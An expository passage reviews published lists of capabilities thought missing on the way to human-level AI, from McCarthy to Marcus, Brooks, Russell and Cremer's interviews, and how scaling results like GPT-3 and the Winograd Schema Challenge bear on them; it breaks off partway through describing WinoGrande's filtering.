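# Lists of missing breakthroughs on the way to human-level AI, and how they have fared

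## What the lists claimed and why forecasters used them

Human-level artificial intelligence means a computer system that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do. AI research officially began in 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues organised a summer programme at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and solve problems that only people could then solve, and they expected significant progress on at least one of these by the end of the summer. Progress took much longer, as Stuart Russell noted in *Human Compatible* (2019). In the decades after the programme, several prominent researchers, including McCarthy and Russell, published lists of what machines still lacked, such as common sense, language understanding and long-range planning.

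Forecasters took an interest in these lists because they bear on how soon human-level AI could arrive. If the missing items require scientific discoveries, human-level AI cannot arrive before those discoveries, and faster computers alone will not produce it. If engineers can get the same items by enlarging existing systems, it could arrive soon.

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, and it began to produce major advances in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation around 2011. A language model is a system, now a neural network, that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text given what came before. Pretraining is its first and largest training stage, in which it learns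 to predict text from an enormous collection. Scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computing power, using broadly the same method. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a higher numerical reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

### The argument behind a list

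The reasoning usually runs as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs capabilities A, B and C.
2. Present methods cannot supply them, however much data and computing power they get.
3. So somebody must have new ideas first.
4. Nobody can schedule new ideas, so the date is distant, or else unknowable.

McCarthy (2007) gave a very short version in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers. He wrote that the field's ultimate aim was programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do, a slightly wider target than intellectual tasks because it includes action. Most AI researchers, he said, believed that this required new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would happen. He singled out common sense as the area where machines were furthest from people, even though researchers had worked on it since the 1950s, and he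 thought it too needed more new ideas.

McCarthy also mentioned a few people who disagreed and thought existing methods would be enough. They were thinking of large numbers of programs of the kind people were already writing, together with vast databases of facts in formal languages, rather than scaling in today's sense.

This line of thought competed with a simpler way of forecasting, which was to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and then work out when computers will match it. McCarthy thought the computers of thirty years earlier, in the late 1970s, were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". On that view, processor speeds don't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. Russell also thought the bottleneck was algorithms rather than hardware, according to Rohin Shah's summary of the book for an AI safety newsletter. A list of missing breakthroughs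 gave forecasters something to track other than hardware.

McCarthy also argued that if people outperform computers at a task, or computers match people only by using a lot of computation, then the designers do not understand the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently. By this standard, a chess program that beats the world champion by examining 200 million positions a second is as much a sign of its designers' ignorance as an achievement. Someone who accepts this principle will not cross an item off a list merely because a machine now performs well, while someone who cares only about what machines can do will. Much of the later disagreement over whether a gap has closed comes from this difference.

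### Rutherford, Szilard and the length of the wait

Step 4 conflates two conclusions, that the arrival date is unknowable and that it is distant. McCarthy drew only the first. Russell went further and used a story from nuclear physics to argue that needing breakthroughs doesn't guarantee a long wait.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists knew that atomic nuclei stored immense amounts of energy, but most thought it impossible to tap. The next morning the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk, and came up with the neutron-induced chain reaction, in which the neutrons released by one nuclear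 reaction set off the next. In Russell's telling, the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in under twenty-four hours. He repeated the story in a getAbstract interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, where he agreed that human-level AI was several breakthroughs away but added that breakthroughs "can happen overnight".

The story shows that an eminent expert can be certain, and a crucial idea can be missing, one day before somebody has the idea, so a missing idea alone doesn't imply a long wait. But it doesn't show how quickly missing ideas are usually found, and Russell chose the case because it is so striking. In research on common sense, McCarthy was still asking for new ideas in 2007, after half a century of active work. Szilard also needed only one insight, whereas Russell thought AI needed several, and an insight still has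 to be turned into a working machine. Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor in 1934, and the first patent for a nuclear weapon followed in France in 1939.

Russell told the story to answer colleagues who had begun to deny that AI could ever reach its goal, not to forecast when it would. In the same pages, he wrote that success was "quite unlikely" within the next few years. He also had a more recent example of such confidence proving wrong. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, which some experts had not expected before 2097, if ever.

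### The rival view: known methods, scaled up

Russell accepted that new ideas must come first and disputed only what this implies about dates. Others questioned whether new ideas were needed at all. By 2016 researchers in AI safety had a term, "prosaic AGI", for a system that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the same as human-level AI.) The term described a possibility worth preparing for, though not necessarily a likely one. Shah raised the same possibility in response to Russell's book. He could imagine powerful systems arising from learning alone, without any of the conceptual breakthroughs Russell had outlined, and he suspected that this belief implicitly drove the research at OpenAI and DeepMind.

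Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) made the historical case for that belief. Sutton saw the same pattern repeated over seventy years of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which improves for a while and then stalls, and a more general method that exploits cheaper computation overtakes it. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in the contents of minds, such as ways to think about space or objects, and build only methods that can discover such contents.

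This is a problem for the lists, which mostly consist of things minds contain or do. If Sutton is right, a list might correctly describe what a finished system will be able to do and still be a poor guide to what anyone has to invent. But his essay does not show that the methods of 2019 were sufficient. Hidden Markov models, learning by self-play and deep networks were all new ideas once. His lesson is about which kinds of ideas succeed, and it is consistent with needing more of them.

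Measurements followed within a year. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss of each, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. When neither data nor training time held the model back, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

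Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position, and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^–0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. For computing power, allocated optimally, the exponent is 0.050. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much computation. The returns are small, but they held steady over more than six orders of magnitude. The proportions of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered within reasonable limits. These results counted against the expectation that progress would depend on clever redesign.

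Kaplan and colleagues hedged this. They cautioned that the trend had to level off eventually and that their equations contradicted one another at scales far beyond those they had tested. They also did not know whether a lower loss would mean better performance on real language tasks. That link is crucial for judging the lists, because none of them included lower loss as an item. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes such laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ between experimental regimes, not as universal theorems.

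*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), published in May 2020, was the first large test of the link. It started from a gap like those on the lists. People can usually pick up a new language task from a brief instruction or a few examples, whereas the language systems of the day needed further training on thousands of examples for each task. The team at OpenAI tried to close the gap mainly by making the model larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and the team described their training approach as similar, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. They then tested in-context learning, in which the task is written into the prompt, with no examples, one example, or typically ten to a hundred, and the model's weights stay unchanged.

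On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in its prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was the best at the time for a system that answered without looking anything up, even counting systems trained specifically for the task. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models benefited more on average from examples in the prompt. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability to take on unfamiliar tasks from few or no examples as mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who met to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that such capabilities emerged "merely from scaling", and that several expected the trend to continue with still larger models.

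The result also upset the assumption that a program must understand language before it can learn much by reading. McCarthy had written in 2007 that programs did not yet understand language well enough to do this, but GPT-3 got whatever understanding it had from pretraining on 570 gigabytes of text.

Brown and colleagues also reported clear failures in judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests. They left open whether the model learned new tasks from the prompt or merely recognised patterns from its training. They concluded that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems, but did not claim that scale would suffice. GPT-3 made it harder to assume that a gap needs a new idea just because current systems have it. Each of the other gaps on the lists has to be judged separately.

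### Four claims in one item

A researcher who puts an item on a list may be claiming any or all of the following:

- The gap exists: machines really cannot do this now.
- It matters: a system without it would fall short of human level.
- It needs a new idea, and more data, computing power or engineering within known methods will not close it.
- It will take long.

A forecaster can be right on some of these points and wrong on others, as Go shows. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that Go programs were very bad players in spite of considerable effort, and he was right that the gap existed. He thought programs lacked a mechanism that people use, which is to divide a position into parts, analyse them separately and then consider how they interact. Nine years later AlphaGo won. In Sutton's account of computer Go, attempts to build in human understanding of the game proved irrelevant or worse once search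 worked at scale, helped by self-play that taught programs to estimate how good a position was. If self-play at that scale counts as a new idea, then closing the gap did need one, though not the one McCarthy had named. He said only that the breakthrough would come "sooner or later", so his timing can't be judged early or late. A machine that plays Go superbly may still be unable to do most other things, so the victory did little to close the distance to human-level AI.

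A list may also be too short. As Shah reads him, Russell thought the breakthroughs he named looked necessary, but that others might turn out to be needed after them. If so, human-level AI would still be some way off after every breakthrough on the list had been made.

Anyone who wants to judge the lists therefore has several jobs to do, preferably in this order:

1. Establish what each author wrote, when, and about what target. Even Russell varies: the passage on breakthroughs in his book concerns superhuman intelligence, while the interview is about human-level AI.
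2. Turn each item into a test, and decide what result would count as closing the gap before looking at any results.
3. Grade the item on current evidence, allowing for tests that flatter the machine. Brown and colleagues found a few benchmarks on which GPT-3's score may have been inflated because the test material was in its training data.
4. Record how the progress came about, whether through scaling, a new training method, or aids outside the model such as tools and stored notes. Without this the claim that an item needs a new idea cannot be checked at all.
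5. Compare the timing with what the author predicted, and give no marks either way to an author who predicted nothing.
6. Ask whether closing the gap brought machines as much closer to human level as the author supposed it would.

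## Collecting the lists and comparing their items

The people who wrote these lists had different aims. McCarthy was setting problems for researchers who, like him, wrote knowledge down in formal logic and had a program reason from it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wanted to persuade AI researchers that deep learning had to be combined with other methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought talk of superintelligence was far ahead of what machines could do. These aims affected what they counted as missing, so it helps to look at each list separately before merging them.

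### McCarthy's problems for logical AI

McCarthy (1988), in *What's Left to Do in Artificial Intelligence*, a note of less than a page, named three things that programs needed in order to become as intelligent as people:

- a language general enough to express a database of common sense knowledge, without having to list every exception to every rule;
- the ability to split a problem into parts, think about each part separately and then think about how they interact;
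- a way to write down rules of thumb for a particular subject as statements the program can use, because a program that reasons by logic otherwise has far too many possible steps to search.

The second item is the one he blamed for the weakness of Go programs. He was sure that the three were not all.

McCarthy's longer treatment, *From Here to Human-Level AI*, dates from 1996, although one version cites a textbook from 1998. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* reprinted it in 2007. Its central distinction is between two situations a reasoner can be in. In a bounded informatic situation, a person has decided beforehand which phenomena to take into account. An astronomer who calculates orbits from Newton's law of gravity leaves out the gas escaping from a comet, and if that gas turns out to matter, a person has to write a new theory. In the common sense informatic situation, the known facts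 are incomplete, and any fact might turn out to be relevant.

McCarthy illustrated this with an exam question about how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody can write down in advance everything a grader would need to know to mark such answers. McCarthy thought that almost all experimental work in AI had stayed within bounded situations, and that the key to human-level AI was getting systems to work outside them.

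He thought this required two abilities in particular. The first is nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that one would withdraw on learning more. People do this, but in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels a conclusion. A travel agent assumes that customers will wear clothes to the airport, and doesn't list clothing among the requirements for flying, but would reconsider given evidence to the contrary. The second is elaboration tolerance, the ability to add to a description of a problem without starting over. For example, someone who has worked out the barometer's fall can then take into account a stopwatch's precision. McCarthy tried about 25 such additions on the classic missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

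The paper closes with seven problems: common sense knowledge of the world, languages that can express what a person or robot learns about it, elaboration tolerance, nonmonotonic reasoning, contexts that a program can reason about, introspection, and a uniform treatment of action. Elsewhere in the paper, he calls rules of thumb the largest qualitative gap between people and computers. He proposed writing them down as statements in 1959, and admits that in almost forty years neither he nor anyone else had made a start.

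McCarthy expected any approach to human-level AI to face these problems, whether or not it used logic. But he doubted that a finished program would have an internal structure for each one. Most of the list therefore describes problems a program must handle without specifying how.

### What the critics of deep learning found missing

By 2016 both the dominant method and the complaints about it had changed. That year Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman published *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. In 2019 Robert Long and Asya Bergal collected such arguments in AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, and credited the 2016 paper with identifying two gaps. The first was building causal models of the world that are rich and flexible enough to explain things. The second was learning to learn, which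 means carrying lessons from one task to others. The 2016 paper also stressed that people learn complex rules much more efficiently than machines do.

The longest list by a single critic came from Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a paper with the subtitle *A Critical Appraisal*. His target was artificial general intelligence, which he described as human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. He thought deep learning might be approaching a wall, and gave ten challenges:

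1. It needs a great deal of data. Tell a person that a "schmister" is a sister aged over 10 and under 21, and they can immediately work out whether they have any. Deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition in words.
2. It transfers poorly. A program that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.
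3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles to draw conclusions that a text implies without stating them.
5. It is opaque, because its millions or billions of parameters carry no labels that a person can read.
6. It combines badly with existing knowledge. A network that learned how towers of blocks fall had to approximate the physics from pixels, since nobody had given it Newton's laws.
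7. It does not inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a stable world, which suits the fixed rules of Go better than it suits politics or economics.
9. Its answers are often good approximations that nobody can fully trust. Vision systems took lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because developers cannot guarantee that a system will work on new kinds of data.

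Marcus thought several of these had a common root. In 1997 he had trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The networks read and wrote numbers as binary digits, so that 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. Marcus trained them only on even numbers. They then handled some new even numbers but failed on every odd one, such as by returning 14 when given 15. Every even number has a 0 in the ones place, so the correct output for that unit had always been 0 during training. The networks could fill in cases among their training examples but could not extend the rule beyond them. Marcus regarded the need for large amounts of data, poor transfer, weak inference and the ease of fooling a network as extensions of this failure. If he was right, his list contains fewer than ten separate obstacles, and a method that generalised better could remove several at once.

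Judea Pearl, who works on the mathematics of cause and effect, developed Marcus's seventh item in much more detail. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018), he distinguished three levels of question. Questions of association are about what goes with what, such as whether taller children know more words. Questions of intervention are about what will happen if somebody acts, such as whether making a child taller would teach it words. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Each level is strictly more powerful than the one below, and Pearl placed deep learning at the lowest. To answer questions at the higher levels, a system needs a causal model, which he drew as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Data alone can narrow down the possible graphs, because some pairs of variables stop being related once other variables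 are held fixed, and other pairs start to be. According to *Deep learning* (2018), a blog post that reviews both critics, Pearl's main claim is that causal analysis with such models is an essential step towards human-level reasoning.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described a related programme in 2019 under the name "System 2", the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. He wanted to extend deep learning to this kind of thought. The table below omits his programme because it was more a research plan than a list of gaps.

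### Brooks's hard things and Russell's four breakthroughs

Brooks judged machines by whether they could do certain jobs, such as caring for an elderly person at home or designing something like a dialysis ward. In 2018 Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, chose seven capabilities that such systems would need and that AI could hardly manage. He stressed that many others were as hard and that he had picked these seven to give some range.

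Brooks began with perception. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light because human vision corrects for the lighting, and he did not expect networks trained on labelled pictures to happen to learn this correction. His second item was manipulation. The robot hand that his company sold in 2017 had the same basic two-fingered design as one he had programmed at Stanford forty years earlier. The other five were reading a book, diagnosing and repairing things around a house, relating the movements of people and robots to maps, writing or debugging a computer program, and bonding with humans.

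Brooks thought maps were closest and programming was furthest away, "not even in the same galaxy". To show why programming was so hard for AI, he sent two colleagues a one-line routine with meaningless variable names, and one of them worked out that it reversed a list. He then explained a short routine from a text editor and guaranteed that no AI program of the day could have deduced as much. He was confident that no AI would meet the requirements for a degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for more than fifty years. In the first part of the essay, which AI Impacts quote, he suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years.

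The last part of the essay turns to what researchers should do. There Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, set four goals:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old, who can see a giraffe once, in a drawing, and recognise it afterwards in any form;
- the language understanding of a four-year-old, who can follow a conversation among several people and make sense of half-finished sentences;
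- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces and pick up a cat safely;
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who knows that a person who left the room will look for a toy where they last saw it, even though somebody has since moved it.

Brooks refused to set a test for any of his goals. He argued that a test built for people measures general competence only because people pass it in a human way, and he pointed to a program that had outdone MIT undergraduates on a calculus exam in 1961. He wanted informed people to judge a system after spending a long time with both the system and children of the right age. That standard is hard to game, but it also makes it hard to determine whether a system has met his goals.

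Brooks also wanted a program that looks after its own continued existence, which none of the child-level goals covers. He recalled somebody remarking that Lee Sedol had a cup of coffee, whereas AlphaGo had 200 engineers to supply its processors, feed it moves and restart it when necessary.

Russell's 2019 list is the shortest of the later ones. In Rohin Shah's summary, it has four items: understanding language or common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing mental activity. Cumulative learning is the machine counterpart of the way human cultures build up knowledge. Discovering hierarchy means grouping small actions into larger ones, so that a system can plan far ahead without considering each movement. Managing mental activity means deciding what to think about next. Russell offered these as examples of the breakthroughs needed, and each could occupy a research field.

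### Cremer's interviews

Each of these lists records what one author or small group happened to think of. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford, collected limitations more systematically. In 2019 and early 2020 she interviewed 25 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each, and asked them what stood between deep learning and "high-level machine intelligence". She defined this as a system or set of systems that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This target is narrower than Brooks's because it leaves out physical skill.

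Cremer chose participants for variety in discipline, seniority and employer rather than at random. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone count nine specialists in machine learning and five in other parts of AI, along with philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists, an engineer and researchers who study brains and animal minds. Most of them worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco area. Cremer asked them, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do and which limitations others seemed not to notice. Even an optimist would name gaps when asked such questions, so the length of the resulting list does not measure how pessimistic the group was.

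The 2020 paper turns the answers into 34 milestones, and Cremer's full account of the interviews lists 40 limitations. The limitations range from grammar and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) to proposing theories and conscious perception. She kept each expert's own wording, so some entries probably describe the same problem twice. The list shows which objections experts were raising just before GPT-3, but she did not report how many people named each limitation because the sample could not support such counts.

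Cremer then looked for questions that optimists and pessimists both brought up in support of opposite conclusions. She found five:

- Abstraction: do neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Generalisation: is their success on unseen examples a reason for optimism?
- Explanatory models: does human-level performance require compressed causal models of the world, and can deep learning build them?
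- Planning: will sufficiently complex training environments be enough for long-range, hierarchical planning to emerge?
- Intervention: does a system have to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support this?

Pessimists took a gap such as poor grammar as a sign that an insight was missing. Optimists looking at the same gap thought that deep learning would close it, often through more data and computation, or that intelligence didn't require the missing ability. One pessimist compared the belief in continued progress to a religion. One of the more optimistic interviewees thought anyone who put the chance of success within ten years at 0.1% was far too sure of their own model of the world.

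Cremer and Whittlestone also mapped how milestones might depend on one another, and found two that might unlock the most others. The first was symbol-like representation, which they thought might support grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. The second was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge, which might make continual learning possible. They drew the map themselves, without a panel of experts, and called it preliminary. Still, it gives a reason not to treat the items on a list as independent.

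### The items merged

The table merges the items into twenty gaps. A capability is something an outsider can see a system do. A mechanism is something inside the system that an author believed it must have. A property is a general quality of the system, such as being open to inspection.

| Gap | Kind | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Capability (for McCarthy in 1988, a mechanism) | McCarthy, Marcus, Brooks, Russell, Cremer and Whittlestone |
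| Understanding language and texts | Capability | Marcus, Brooks, Russell, Cremer and Whittlestone |
| Reasoning about causes and the effects of actions | Capability | McCarthy, Lake and co-authors, Marcus, Pearl, Cremer and Whittlestone |
| Learning from few examples | Capability | Lake and co-authors, Marcus, Brooks, Cremer and Whittlestone |
| Transfer to new tasks and situations | Capability | Lake and co-authors, Marcus, Cremer and Whittlestone |
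| Building on earlier knowledge without starting over | Capability | McCarthy, Russell, Cremer and Whittlestone |
| Splitting up problems and planning far ahead | Capability | McCarthy, Russell, Cremer and Whittlestone |
| Control over one's own thinking | Capability | McCarthy, Russell, Cremer and Whittlestone |
| Coping with a changing world | Capability | Marcus, Cremer and Whittlestone |
| Perception | Capability | Brooks, Cremer and Whittlestone |
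| Manual dexterity and household repair | Capability | Brooks |
| Writing and debugging programs | Capability | Brooks |
| Social understanding | Capability | Brooks |
| Nonmonotonic reasoning and formal contexts | Mechanism | McCarthy |
| Hierarchical or symbol-like representations | Mechanism | Marcus, Cremer and Whittlestone |
| Built-in prior knowledge | Mechanism | Marcus, Brooks |
| Transparency | Property | Marcus, Cremer and Whittlestone |
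| Resistance to being fooled | Property | Marcus, Brooks |
| Ease of building dependable systems | Property | Marcus |
| Conscious experience | Property | Cremer and Whittlestone |

The test for closing a gap depends on whether the missing item is a capability, a mechanism or a property. When a system attempts a capability, a sceptic and an enthusiast can at least agree on what it did. A system may perform well and still lack the mechanism an author asked for, as McCarthy complained of chess programs, but the author may also have been wrong to think the mechanism necessary. Lacking a property such as transparency may not prevent human-level AI. People cannot inspect their own neurons, and Marcus himself thought it unclear how much transparency would matter in the long run. AI Impacts similarly left out arguments about inner features such as consciousness, because a system that performs at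 human level will change the world whether or not it has them.

### One name, several problems

Common sense is one of the most widely shared items in the table, and its authors were asking for different things.

In 1988, McCarthy thought the missing piece was a formal language for writing down common sense. Such a language could exist with hardly any facts recorded in it. By the time of the longer paper, he wanted something broader, a system that can determine on its own which facts are relevant to a problem.

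Marcus wanted answers to questions that people handle without any direct training. His examples, taken from a review he had written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, were whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to solve such problems with deep learning.

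Brooks thought machines need common sense to read, because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. He described the skill as narrowing the options from everything a sentence could possibly mean, to what is plausible, to what is probable. For example, German uses different verbs for "working" in "the telephone is working" and "the electrician is working". Brooks noted that Google's and Bing's translators already got this right, though they still failed on longer passages.

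A program that answered every question about carrots and shirts would satisfy Marcus's examples, but it might contain nothing McCarthy would have recognised as a language for common sense, and it might lose track of a novel partway through. Anyone who says that machines now have common sense, or still don't, has to say which of these they mean.

Hierarchy also means different things on different lists. Marcus mostly meant the structure of sentences, although he expected similar difficulties in planning and movement, while Russell meant the structure of action.

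### Whether agreement counts as evidence

Five entries in the table name common sense, and five name causes. How much should that persuade anyone?

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a critic would name a gap with probability 0.6 if closing it required a new idea, and with probability 0.3 if it did not. One critic naming the gap then doubles the odds that it requires a new idea. Three critics who reached that view separately multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, or eight. If the second and third just repeated the first, the odds only double.

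These authors were far from independent of one another. On common sense, Brooks reprinted the abstract of Davis and Marcus's article, and in his last part he copied a list of ten things that Marcus wanted to build into AI systems. Marcus relied on work by Lake's group on the efficiency of human learning, and cited Pearl on causality. Marcus and Brooks both used doctored stop signs to show how easily deep learning fails. Brooks, who had arrived at Stanford's AI laboratory in 1977, also cited McCarthy's 1958 paper on common sense.

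The overlap is easy to see in the AI Impacts collection, which has eight arguments based on the details of current methods, six of them about missing capacities. Marcus is a source for all eight, once as co-author with Davis, and four cite nobody else, so these arguments largely reflect one person's views rather than a survey of opinion.

However, a paper that cites an earlier claim may also test it. In 2001 Marcus conjectured that a certain kind of neural network would have trouble extending sentence structure to unfamiliar cases. Lake and Marco Baroni later tested more modern networks of that family on made-up commands such as "jump around left twice". The best result fell from 99.9% to 20.8% when the test commands were longer than any in training. Their experiment built on Marcus's worry but could have contradicted it, so it adds evidence that another essay would not have.

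A second problem is that researchers who expected existing methods to suffice had little reason to list what those methods lacked. Long and Bergal began with well-known criticisms and searched for more, since they were collecting the case against current methods and did not claim to weigh both sides. Agreement among people selected for being critics is unsurprising. Cremer's interviews partly correct for this because they include optimists, but her interviewees, too, could have read Marcus, and without counts nobody can tell how many raised a given point unprompted.

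The agreement still supports the weaker claims well. McCarthy concluded that machines lacked common sense through logic, Marcus through psychology and Brooks through robots. They did so over thirty years and with very different machines in mind, which is good evidence that they were right. The claim that matters most to a forecaster is that closing the gap would take a new idea, and Cremer's experts disagreed about that.

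### What the lists left out

None of the lists by McCarthy, Marcus or Brooks includes in-context learning, which Brown and colleagues demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020.

Some items come close to describing the result. Marcus uses schmister to ask for a machine that can learn from a definition in words. Cremer and Whittlestone list "meta-learning", the ability to learn how best to learn in each domain, as one milestone and adapting immediately to newly given rules as another. All three writers saw the need but did not name this way of meeting it.

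The lists also omit aids outside the model, such as search engines. Brooks mentioned in passing a remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who used Google's search engine while translating and pointed out that Google's translation program had no such help. Brooks did not include access to a search engine in his list.

Marcus did discuss a version of the training method behind GPT-3. Among the places to look for something better, he included systems that learn from video by predicting the next frame, which requires no human labeling. Pretraining applies the same principle to text. Marcus called the approach useful, but he continued to look elsewhere for the tools that deep learning lacked.

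## Turning a listed gap into a test

Researchers can't measure common sense directly, so they test machines on a task that seems to require it. Such a proxy test can mislead because a task that people solve with common sense may have another solution that nobody thought of.

### From a gap to a grade

A careful way to turn an item into a test has five steps:

1. State the item as its author meant it, using the author's own examples. For Marcus's version of common sense, that means questions about carrots and polyester shirts.
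2. Choose a proxy test, and write down why a system without the capability ought to fail it.
3. Check the test. Find out whether its questions are in the training data, whether a crude program can answer them, whether the answer key is right, and whether scores hold up when someone changes details that shouldn't matter.
4. Decide which score will count as success before looking at any results.
5. Look for the same capability in real use, where nobody has prepared the questions.

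The item then gets one of four grades:

- Met: systems reach the threshold on tests that survive checking, and they show the capability in ordinary use.
- Met on proxy tests only: systems reach the threshold, but there is another way to get the score, or real use doesn't bear it out.
- Partly met: systems do a substantial part of what the author asked for and clearly fail at another part.
- Open: systems remain far below the threshold, or nobody has a test good enough to tell.

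Each grade also comes with a note on how the progress was made. If scaling closed the gap, the author was wrong to think it needed a new idea. If a new training method closed it, by changing what the system learns from or what its training rewards, that counts at least partly in the author's favour. If the progress came from aids outside the model, such as search engines, the whole system has the capability, but the model alone may still lack it. Progress often comes from more than one of these sources, and sometimes nobody has separated their effects.

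### A worked example: the Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a common-sense test made of paired sentences. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." "It" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after a similar pair in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis.

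The two sentences have the same grammar, so grammar cannot settle the question. A reader apparently has to know that an object won't fit into a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. Other schemas require knowledge of people. In one, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened. "He" refers to Bob if he is described as hurt, and to Charlie if he is described as ungrateful.

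The pairing also protects the test against simple tricks. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque ruled out pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away by itself, such as a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant.

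In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe what happened next. Several of them had a stake in the challenge. Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas, and Vid Kocijan built the first system to do much better than chance. Marcus is also an author.

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, which the organisers used to screen entrants before the schemas themselves. The best system scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge, but their builders had included only what the published examples required, and the systems did no better than chance on new ones.

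Language models then improved quickly on the standard set of 273 sentences. In the table, BERT is a pretrained language model from Google, and RoBERTa is one from Facebook.

| System | Date | Further training on pronoun problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program that gathers relevant facts | 2018 | No | 57.1% |
| Small custom language model | 2018 | No | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% |
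| BERT | May 2019 | Yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | November 2019 | Yes | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% |

Whether this counts as passing depends on the threshold. A threshold of 90% was met in November 2019. There are two candidates for a human threshold, because one study found that people got 92.1% on a subset of the sentences and another reported 86.5% on the whole set. GPT-3 beats the lower figure, but nothing in the table reaches the higher one. Levesque's collaborators had asked for accuracy "close to 100%", which is open to interpretation.

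In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting giveaways in the sentences. In one original schema, a tree crashes through a roof, and somebody has to get "it" repaired or removed. People talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees, so a program can answer from word associations alone. Other researchers had found 37 such sentences among the 273.

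Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to write many more problems, and kept about 53,000 after other workers had checked them. They then filtered these by machine:

1. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 problems and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on 10,000 embeddings picked at random, and had each classifier guess the answers to the remaining problems.
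3. They gave each problem a score, equal to the number of correct guesses divided by the number of all guesses.
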